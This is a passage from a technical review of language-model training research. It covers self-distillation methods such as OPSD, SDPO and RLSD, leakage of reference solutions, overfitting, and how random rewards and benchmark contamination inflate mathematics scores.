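All these techniques leave the learner to work out the answer, and it may fail even when the feedback is good. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. One model attempted a problem, a second model with access to the correct solution wrote targeted feedback with the answer masked, and the first model tried again. Even Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, a leading model at the time, fell short of the accuracy it should have reached by using the feedback fully.

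Cupiał and colleagues provide evidence on newer models. They also separated the effect of comments from that of simply trying again, which earlier studies often hadn't done. The table shows the average share of problems solved within ten attempts:

| Task | No comments | Student's own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
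| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Good comments clearly help, though the last column slightly overstates the benefit because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. The teachers in this table didn't have the answer key, so some of the remaining failures must be due to poor comments. The tests in which Gemma 4 teachers did have the answer are closer to *Feedback Friction*. In those tests, students still failed more than half of the language puzzles and more than half of the grid puzzles after ten attempts.

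The choice of student model explained more than three quarters of the variation in improvement on every task, while the choice of teacher explained at most about 13%. A student that solves more problems at first doesn't always improve more with comments. In programming, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of the problems at the first attempt and gained 13 points from further attempts with comments, while Gemma 4 31B went from 57.5% to 91%.

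So friction isn't a fixed limit, and on some tasks a newer model can make most of the possible improvement using comments that withhold the answer. If a learner can't use such comments, stating more of the solution will raise its score, but it may still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

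## What happens when a model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the answer?

Trainers can also use a solution without showing the learner any of it. In self-distillation, they give the solution only to a copy of the model that serves as the teacher. The teacher is no more capable than the learner, but its predictions depend on the solution, so training the learner to imitate them can leak the label.

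### A signal for every token

For 17 × 24, treating each number as one token, a training step works like this:

1. The learner sees only the question and writes an attempt that includes "17 × 4 = 48".
2. The teacher gets the question and a solution that contains "17 × 4 = 68". It writes nothing itself. It reads the learner's attempt and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
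3. The algorithm compares the two sets of probabilities. After "17 × 4 =", the learner might give 60% to "48" and 30% to "68", while the teacher gives them 3% and 95%.
4. The algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters to narrow the gap. The push on each token is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the learner's, so "68" gets +0.65 and "48" gets −0.57.

GRPO would penalise every token of this attempt equally, including those in the correct line "17 × 20 = 340". Self-distillation applies most of the correction where the attempt went wrong, without anyone having to write a comment on the error.

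The two best-known versions appeared within days of each other in January 2026. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) shows the teacher a reference solution from the training data. "On-policy" means that the learner trains on its own attempts. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) needs no stored solution, because it shows the teacher one of the learner's successful attempts at the same question, along with any error messages from running a failed program. OPSD keeps the teacher's parameters fixed, while SDPO slowly updates them toward the learner's.

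*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the many papers that followed and reports that OPSD matched GRPO in mathematics with one attempt per problem of up to 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in tokens. In one comparison at equal budgets, an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

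### A loss that cannot reach zero

When Yang and colleagues trained a model with OPSD, its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, it mentioned an unseen "reference solution" more and more often. They also tried comparing the two copies on only one token at each position. Leaks were most frequent when they used the teacher's most probable token and least frequent when they used the learner's, but leaks increased over training in every version.

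Their explanation starts from the fact that the learner doesn't know which solution the teacher has read. Suppose 17 × 24 has two equally likely reference solutions, one that splits 24 into 20 and 4 and one that uses column multiplication. The teacher gives the opening word "Split" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first solution and 0.1 after reading the second. Otherwise it writes "Column". The learner has to choose one probability for both cases. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's prediction from the teacher's, here in bits:

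| Learner's probability for "Split" | Loss if the reference splits | Loss if it uses columns | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.54 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 0 | 1.27 |

The learner's best prediction is 0.5, which still leaves a loss of 0.53 bits. This loss equals the mutual information between the token and the reference, which is how much knowing the reference reduces uncertainty about the teacher's next token, on average. Without the reference, "Split" and "Column" are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the reference reduces that to 0.47 bits.

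Yang and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

average loss = divergence of the learner from the average teacher + mutual information between token and reference

The proof takes three steps:

1. For each reference, the loss averages log(teacher / learner) over the teacher's possible next tokens. This logarithm equals log(teacher / average teacher) + log(average teacher / learner).
2. Averaged over the references, the first term is the mutual information, by definition, and the second is the learner's divergence from the average teacher.
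3. The first term doesn't involve the learner, so no amount of training can reduce it.

But each update uses only one reference. A learner at 0.5 gets a push of +0.4 on "Split" when the teacher has read the solution that splits 24, and −0.4 when it has read the other. These pushes cancel on average, but Yang and colleagues argue that they don't fully cancel over a real training run. In their account, the learner first moves towards the average teacher, which is useful. After that, the remaining pushes are mostly reference-specific, and they teach the learner to associate each question with its reference.

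### When each question has only one reference

The example assumed two possible solutions, but a training set usually has one per question. If 17 × 24 always comes with the solution that splits 24, every update pushes the learner in the same direction. A learner that recognises the question can raise the probability of "Split" to 0.9, which reduces its loss on that token to zero. So on the training data, a learner with enough capacity gets below the 0.53-bit floor by memorising which solution belongs to which question.

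Yang and colleagues reply that the learner cannot see the reference or work it out from the question, so it should still treat the reference as uncertain. That is reasonable for new questions, where the learner can't know which method a solution would have used, but it doesn't establish a limit on the training loss. The theorem is better read as giving the lowest loss a learner can reach without memorising. Their measurements are consistent with this, since the gap between the two copies dropped briefly and then stayed level.

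It is less clear that memorised references caused the observed leaks. The training set has about 123,000 questions, and each step uses 256. If the leakage test used the same settings, 100 steps covered about 25,600 questions, so the learner would have seen most questions at most once and had little opportunity to learn which solution went with which question.

The phrase "reference solution" also has a simpler explanation. The teacher always has a solution in its prompt, so it may use the phrase regardless of which solution it is given. If it uses the phrase equally often with every solution, the mutual information for that phrase is zero. The average teacher still uses it, so a learner that matched the average teacher perfectly would refer to a solution it had never seen. The theorem covers information that differs between references, so it doesn't cover this shared habit, which may be the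 most visible leak.

The habit of mentioning hidden information is easy to suppress. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and help shoppers by calling software tools. The teacher model saw information about what a stronger model had done. The teacher and learner differed greatly on a few tokens that referred to this information, such as "hint", so the researchers penalised the learner for using them. The penalty made little difference to final performance. Mentions of the hidden information are therefore a useful warning sign, but removing them doesn't necessarily make the model better at the task.

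### Letting the teacher set only the size of an update

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is called RLSD, short for RLVR with self-distillation. It starts from GRPO. Whether an answer is right decides whether its tokens become more or less probable, and the teacher decides only by how much:

token's advantage = answer's advantage × (1 − λ + λ × weight)

In a well-rewarded answer, a token's weight is the teacher's probability for it divided by the learner's. In a badly rewarded answer the ratio is inverted, so tokens that are less likely under the teacher than under the learner are penalized more. The weight is limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, and the mixing factor λ starts at 0.5, so the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. λ falls to zero over the first 50 steps, and from step 50 on the method is ordinary GRPO.

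The model worked on questions that combine images and text. These are its average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD after 200 steps also beat GRPO after 400. A lead of 2.3 points is surprisingly large for such a mild and temporary adjustment, and Yang and colleagues call their experiments limited. The comparison with OPSD is unequal because the OPSD teacher received full worked solutions from a much larger model, while the RLSD teacher received only the final answer.

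### Does RLSD close every path?

The reference in RLSD is the final answer, which the scorer also uses to judge whether the learner is right. Information in the reference can therefore affect the direction of an update, as in any RLVR method. Yang and colleagues claim that RLSD leaves no mathematical pathway for this. They argue that the direction depends only on the learner's own tokens and on whether the answer was right, and that neither contains information about the reference, but whether the answer was right is determined by comparing it with the reference.

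The weights can also change the direction of an update, because the update is the sum of the pushes from many tokens and the weights change their relative sizes. For instance, if two pushes are equal and at right angles, increasing one by 10% and decreasing the other by 10% turns their sum by almost 6 degrees.

The weights can even decide which of two tokens becomes more probable. Suppose attempts at 17 × 24 open with either "Clearly" or "Let's see", and the choice has no effect on whether the answer is right. The learner uses each half the time, and half its answers are right after either opening. The teacher knows the answer is 408 and prefers "Clearly" by 60% to 40%. At the start of training, the advantages are:

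| Method and opening | In a right answer | In a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, either opening | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| RLSD, "Clearly" | +1.10 | −0.92 | +0.18 |
| RLSD, "Let's see" | +0.90 | −1.10 | −0.20 |

Under GRPO, the choice of opening makes no difference. RLSD favours "Clearly" because the teacher does, even though no single advantage changes sign. The learner therefore picks up some of the confidence of the teacher, which already knows the answer.

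RLSD still limits leakage considerably. It reinforces only text the learner has written, so a learner that rarely mentions a reference solution will rarely get credit for doing so. The 10% cap and the short guidance period further limit the teacher's influence. The paper reports leakage counts for OPSD and its variants but not for RLSD, so the case for RLSD rests on the theorem and its benchmark scores.

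### SDPO on problems it had not trained on

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the main experiments behind SDPO and OPSD. They left out RLSD and similar methods to test teacher imitation on its own.

The original SDPO results in programming came from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition problems with test cases. SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. The training had used every problem in the set, though, with half of each problem's test cases held back. So the final evaluation contained new tests but no new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two equal halves and trained on only one. They ran 200 steps with each of three models, four times each. These are the average changes in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

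| Model | SDPO, training problems and tests | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's gains mostly carried over to new tests for the training problems, which explains why the original evaluation looked so good. But on new problems, all three models did worse than before training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, as we would expect if it had settled on remembered solutions.

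GRPO's gains were also mostly confined to its training problems, but unlike SDPO, it produced some transferable skill. On Qwen3-8B, it gained about 25 points on the training problems and 3.7 on new ones. Any method will overfit if it trains on the same problems often enough. The original SDPO run made about 250 attempts per step. At that rate, it would make 50,000 attempts in 200 steps on half of one benchmark, so the learner must have met each problem many times.

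SDPO learned faster at first. After 80 steps, about the length of the original comparison, it was ahead of GRPO on the training problems with all three models. GRPO overtook it on the two Qwen models after about 160 steps.

Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in science questions and tool use. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all five. In the subject used for training, average accuracy rose by similar amounts, from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But SDPO training on biology, chemistry, physics or materials science lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by about one point. Training on physics with SDPO reduced accuracy in tool use from 57.9% to 12.5%, although this result varied a lot between runs. When the model was trained on tool use, however, average accuracy in the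 other subjects rose 0.9 points with SDPO and fell 2.1 points with GRPO.

### OPSD with the wrong solution

If OPSD works by passing on the solution's content, it should fail when the teacher sees a solution to a different problem. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this, and also tried showing the teacher no solution.

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first, which is called thinking mode. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher had seen the solution and had thinking mode on, while the learner had not seen the solution and had thinking mode off. Changing one of these differences at a time shows which matters.

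Shrestha and Tessier (2026) made similar comparisons two months earlier in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with the learner's thinking mode off. The two studies used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study, model size, teacher | Before training | Right solution | Wrong solution | No solution |
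|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhinarta and colleagues, 8B, thinking | 19.3% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% |
| Adhinarta and colleagues, 1.7B, thinking | 10.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| Adhinarta and colleagues, 8B, not thinking | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, thinking | 35.6% | 59.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 4B, thinking | 35.2% | 57.5% | – | 48.5% |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 1.7B, thinking | 25.3% | 36.1% | – | 32.0% |
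| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, not thinking | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% | – |

Showing the teacher the correct solution brought no clear benefit at 8 billion parameters in either study. In the tests by Adhinarta and colleagues, most of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. The learner learned to reason at length even with its own thinking mode off. Its answers became roughly three to six times as long, and up to 70% of them contained the marker that normally closes a thinking section.

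When the learner had thinking mode on in the test as well, Qwen3-8B's score rose only slightly, from 63.1% to about 65%, whichever solution the teacher had seen.

The results were different for smaller models. Shrestha and Tessier found that the right solution raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points compared with no solution, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's by 4. In the other study, the smallest model also did better with a solution than without one, but the wrong solution worked at least as well as the right one. This suggests that the solution's content may not be responsible for the gain, and that a small model may benefit from having any worked example in the teacher's prompt.

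The last row conflicts with the third. With a teacher that wasn't thinking, Shrestha and Tessier found a gain of at least 24 points where Adhinarta and colleagues found almost none. Part of the difference may arise because Shrestha and Tessier tested these trained models with a setting that discourages repetition, but tested the untrained model without it. The comparison between right and wrong solutions doesn't have this problem, because both used the same setting. Shrestha and Tessier also trained each version only once.

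The solutions did help when Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them directly, by ordinary supervised learning. The model reached 50.0% with thinking mode off, higher than with any version of OPSD. This gain may again come from learning to write longer reasoning.

### Stored solutions or borrowed habits?

These results support two accounts of self-distillation. In one, the learner stores information from the solutions, and in the other, it hardly uses them and mainly copies how the teacher writes and reasons.

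| Finding | If the learner stores solutions | If it copies the teacher's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mention an unseen solution | Fits | Fits, because every informed teacher may mention one |
| SDPO helps only on training problems | Fits | Hard to explain |
| A wrong solution works as well as the right one in OPSD | Hard to explain | Fits |
| The learner's answers become much longer | Not predicted | Fits |

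The two accounts may apply to different experiments. SDPO's learner trained repeatedly on the same coding problems, with a teacher that had seen a working program for each. Shrestha and Tessier ran 300 steps with 32 problems each, or 9,600 problems from a set of 10,000, so their learner trained on each problem about once. Stored solutions would have helped it little, whereas a habit such as reasoning at length can help with every problem.

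Shrestha and Tessier also found that the solution's effect on the teacher accounted for 46% of the initial gap between teacher and learner in mathematics and 39% in science. Adhinarta and colleagues had found, on one example, that the solution barely mattered. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter learner's predictions moved more towards the teacher's thinking mode than towards the effect of the solution. Substituting another problem and its solution produced most of the same similarity.

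The smallest model, trained on science questions, looks most like a case of harmful leakage. Its predictions followed the effect of the correct solution more closely than the effect of a solution to another problem, and this difference was larger than for any other model in the study. It also did worse on all three science benchmarks than the version trained without solutions. However, this was a single run, and in mathematics the same model's scores improved even though its predictions also followed the solution closely.

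Imitating the teacher's habits can also harm the learner. Robert and Qader describe how a teacher that has seen the answer is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe". Training then makes these words rarer in the learner's output, and the learner stops checking its work or trying other approaches. In one study they cite, self-distillation raised the share of problems that a model solved in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

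However, knowing the answer may not be the main cause of this narrowing. When Shrestha and Tessier used a teacher that wasn't thinking, the learner's predictions became much less varied, almost equally so with right and wrong solutions. With a thinking teacher, the predictions became more varied.

### Does imitating the teacher point towards higher reward?

Supporters of self-distillation argue that an informed teacher favours better answers, so moving the model towards it should also raise the expected reward. Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's first update with the one GRPO would make on held-out problems. A cosine similarity of 1 means two updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposed.

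In mathematics, the updates from all 24 OPSD variants on the Qwen models pointed slightly away from the held-out update, with similarities between −0.21 and −0.07. GRPO on the training problems had positive similarities for every model, up to 0.17. In programming, SDPO scored −0.17 on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO scored 0.12. On the larger Qwen model, SDPO's value was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Self-distillation is attractive because its signal is steady, and its updates were almost identical from run to run, but they didn't point towards reward.

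A method with a negative value can still work. OPSD with a thinking teacher greatly improved direct answers even though its first update had a negative value. The comparison covers only one very small step from the untrained model and uses GRPO as the standard. A learner can also improve by switching to an approach that GRPO would have taken much longer to find.

### When the information is something the model lacks

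The mathematics experiments may be a poor test of what privileged information can do, because the Qwen models could already solve many of the problems in thinking mode. Qwen3-8B scored 63.1% with thinking mode on before any training. The teacher could improve the learner just by bringing out this existing ability.

The agents that Penaloza and colleagues trained started with much less ability for training to bring out. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed only 3.4% of the held-out shopping tasks. Their method is also called OPSD, but it adds the teacher's signal to an ordinary task reward. After training with it, the model completed 27.3% of the tasks, compared with 23.9% after training on the reward alone. On travel planning, the figures were 37.5% with their method and 27.5% with the reward alone.

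The learner had not seen these tasks before, so the gains did not come from stored solutions. They also seem to have depended on what information the teacher saw. On travel planning, both Qwen models did best when the teacher saw the stronger model's full actions, and less well when it saw only the tool names or a summary. On the shopping tasks, however, full actions worked worst for the larger Qwen model.

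The task reward may keep such training useful. An agent that imitates the teacher but fails the task still gets a low reward, whereas it would count as successful if training rewarded only imitation. But adding a task reward is not always enough. When Yang and colleagues combined GRPO with OPSD's loss, the model averaged 52.9%, a point below GRPO alone.

### What can a teacher safely see?

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the learner could reconstruct it from what it has when working alone. They take the idea partly from robotics. In one project, a driving program with access to the exact road layout taught another that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained enough information to infer the layout.

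They then rank the kinds of information by how fully each gives away the solution, warning that the evidence is partial and that the order may contain errors. From riskiest to safest, their table runs roughly as follows:

| What the teacher sees | Main result they cite |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5% on an exam benchmark, against 63.0% with no extra information |
| Full worked solution | Models that reason at length did up to 17% worse, in relative terms |
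| First half of a solution | Over 20% fewer shortcuts |
| Plan or hints | 71.3% on the same exam benchmark |
| Critique that rewrites only the wrong steps | 5.3 points better than with a full solution |
| List of criteria for a good answer | More varied answers, with little gain in accuracy |
| Error messages from running code | 48.8% in programming, against 41.2% for GRPO |

The last result, the SDPO score, came from training problems, so it no longer supports putting error messages at the safe end. The exam results come from a strong model teaching a weaker one, which is different from self-distillation.

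Shrestha and Tessier tested the ranking directly, and their results went against it. They trained Qwen3-8B with each of five kinds of reference, using a teacher with thinking mode off, then tested it on 30 competition problems. It scored 61.1% when the teacher saw the standard solution, 66.7% when the teacher saw only the final answer, and 31.1% when the teacher saw an abstract hint. Full reasoning written by the same model in thinking mode worked best, at 69.4%. The gap between the scores for the final answer and the standard solution could be chance, but the hint was clearly worse.

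The hints may have failed because the prompt introduced each one as a "reference solution" and told the teacher to derive "the same final answer", which the hint did not contain. The result shows that revealing less isn't enough to make the teacher's signal useful, but it doesn't show that hints are bad for a teacher to see.

Whether the learner could reconstruct the information also depends on what the learner can already do. Robert and Qader class a final answer as impossible to reconstruct, but in mathematics the answer follows from the question. A learner that can multiply 17 by 24 can reconstruct 408, while one that can't carry digits may be unable to reconstruct even a line of the working. What a teacher can safely see may therefore change as the learner improves. Robert and Qader describe one method that adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees according to the learner's progress,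 which improved average scores by about 1 to 2 points.

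## How can an acquired skill be told from a memorised answer?

A learner that answers 408 to 17 × 24 may have multiplied the numbers or remembered the answer, and the output looks the same either way. To find out which, testers have to change something that would defeat memory but not skill. They have four main ways to do this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Example for 17 × 24 | What it can miss |
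|---|---|---|
| New checks on an old problem | Ask for 24 × 17 | The stored answer is still right |
| New problems of the same kind | Ask for 38 × 56 | The learner may have met this product in earlier training data |
| Problems made after training | Ask for a long calculation that a program has just generated | The learner may have a trick that works only on this type of question |
| A different measure of the same skill | Ask how many bottles fill 17 crates of 24, or which line of a pupil's working is wrong | The new measure may also depend on other skills, such as reading |

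Passing new tests for the same problem is weak evidence of an acquired skill, because a correct memorised answer passes them all. This is why SDPO's gains carried over to new tests but not to new problems.

Held-out problems are a stronger test, although they can still be contaminated, meaning that they also appear in the training text. Problems that nobody had written when the developers collected that text avoid contamination, but a recently generated problem may match an older one. For example, there are only 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, so one that a program picks today is almost certainly in old text.

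The order of the tests isn't strict, because a different measure built from old public questions may be a weaker test than a fresh problem. New questions may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images seemed to be, so testers should compare how much the scores on old and new questions each changed during training.

### Random rewards raised a mathematics score

Much of the RLVR research of 2025 trained one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and measured progress on a few public benchmarks. One of these was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how little such results could prove. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start, using GRPO with several different rewards:

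| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as each attempt got 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct labels, although they can't have given the model any information about which answers were right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained twice with the same random draws, once with 408 in the answer key and once with 409. If training never uses the key, both runs produce the same model, so any gain must come from what was already in the model or in the questions.

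GRPO compares attempts within a group, so if most of the attempts rewarded at random are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. Their effects should cancel out, so the share of right answers among the rewarded attempts probably doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Spurious rewards, which have little or no connection to correctness, rarely helped Llama and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods, one using a single labelled example and the other using the model's own majority answers. Both worked well on Qwen models and mostly failed on the others. Researchers who had tested only Qwen models could easily have credited a new reward with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

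Results differed on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct labels raised it by 15.3. Correct labels had a clear advantage on the 2025 edition, which postdates the training data of all these models, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

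Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, leaving the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points unchanged. The original abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, but the new one attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO that strengthens the model's existing habits. It also states more plainly that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

### Questions with the ending removed

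Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's training data had included the benchmark questions. To test this, they gave models only the start of each question and had them complete it. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

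This is how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Qwen's drop from 53.6% to 2.0% is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen hardly recalled any of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so an old benchmark hasn't necessarily leaked.

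The test needs a comparison like this because some endings are easy to guess. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions exactly and Llama 10.0%, though neither model can have trained on them. The test can also miss contamination, because a model trained on reworded questions, as in the GPQA example, might have memorised the answers but be unable to reproduce the original wording.

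A model that can fill in a question's missing words from memory may still solve the problem by reasoning rather than by recalling the answer. Wu and colleagues found that many of Qwen's responses contained coherent working, which could be real reasoning or a remembered solution. To find out how much the exposure had helped, they needed questions that no model could have seen.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

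Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate RandomCalculation, a set of calculations with 1 to 20 steps that use whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. There are so few two-digit products that a model will have seen them in training, but a random ten-step expression is almost certainly new to it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems, and separately on 700 ten-step problems, and held out 300 of each.

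The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been 0. Instead, correct rewards depended on how close the answer was:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error / correct answer, 1)

The error and the correct answer are both absolute values. For 17 × 24, the answer 388 is off by 20. The first penalty is the full 0.5 and the second is 0.5 × 20/408, or about 0.02, which leaves a reward of 0.48.

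With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so training had done more than make good attempts more frequent. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones soon ruined performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

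Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their results don't rule out ability, because RandomCalculation is a different kind of task as well as a new one. A model may be good at competition problems and still poor at ten steps of decimal arithmetic, in which case there would have been little arithmetic skill for random rewards to bring out. The results are also scored with the formula above, so a rise can mean closer estimates as well as more answers that are exactly right.

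*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memory explanation by hypothesising that spurious rewards make a model stop reasoning in its usual way and retrieve stored answers instead. But this still does not explain how a random number could cause either change.

### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a rewarded token gets no further credit once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a penalised token gets no further blame once its probability has fallen by more than that.

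With random rewards, a token is equally likely to get credit or blame, so the two cancel on average while its probability stays between these limits. Above the upper limit only blame counts, which pushes the probability back down, and below the lower limit only credit counts, which pushes it back up.

A token that starts at 50% can reach both limits, at 60% and 40%, so its probability stays roughly the same. But a token that starts at 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%. It can only hit the lower limit, which pushes its probability up. Over many updates, tokens that the model already strongly prefers become even more likely, even when the updates carry no information about which answers are correct.

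Shao and colleagues think this mechanism strengthens a way of working, whereas Wu and colleagues think it strengthens remembered answers. Wu and colleagues found that correct answers to MATH-500 already had a high probability before training, while correct answers to ten-step arithmetic typically had a probability of 50%. Clipping and contamination are therefore compatible explanations. Contamination could make the model assign a high probability to the right answers, and clipping could then make it give them more often.

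The evidence that clipping is necessary is mixed. Shao and colleagues switched it off in three ways, and none of the runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. But when they repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate limits on the size of the bias and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They find that clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

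### What the untrained model could already do

Shao and colleagues studied the habit of writing Python code most closely. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with Python were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without Python, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of the model's answers contained Python.

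Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama models didn't normally use code and were evidently bad at it.

Python can't be the whole explanation, however. When a particular wrong answer was rewarded only if the response contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder benchmarks. But when the reward was for correct formatting, banning Python removed the gain.

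Wu and colleagues found another reason the starting score was too low. The official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question, made the untrained Qwen models much worse at MATH-500. Without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about the level it later reached through training, so much of the apparent learning was adjustment to a format.

If a different prompt alone can raise the untrained model's score by 15 points, researchers should compare the trained model's score with what the untrained model scores under its own best prompt.

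### Random rewards can work without recall

*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards sometimes help on fresh problems, which contamination alone would not explain. The researchers used intermediate versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published the model at many points in its training, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

After general training on web text, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The developers next trained the model on a smaller collection of high-quality and task-focused text. A version from early in this stage started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

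These gains can't come from recalled answers, because the test problems were new. But the gains were unreliable. Among twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on ability. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. On average, a model that gets six of eight attempts right will have one wrong answer rewarded, while a model that gets only two right will have three. Chen and colleagues also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination in Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. However, they too tested mainly on MATH-500. Their argument also explains more easily why a strong model suffers less from random rewards than why it improves.

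*Probe with Participation Trophies* tests this explanation by separating the answers from the learner. Two versions of OLMo 2, from just before and just after the switch to task-focused text, trained on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was therefore identical. These are the average changes over 16 runs:

| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
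|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers, so the gain must depend partly on the learner. Better answers also helped both versions, which fits Chen and colleagues' account.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction teaches no mathematics, so it probably works by bringing out a way of answering that the model already has.

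*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, regards the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, contamination is well established and probably explains part of the gain. The model's habits and the chat template also explain part of it, since a better prompt alone raised the score so much. The OLMo results show that random rewards can raise a score without leaked questions or correct labels.

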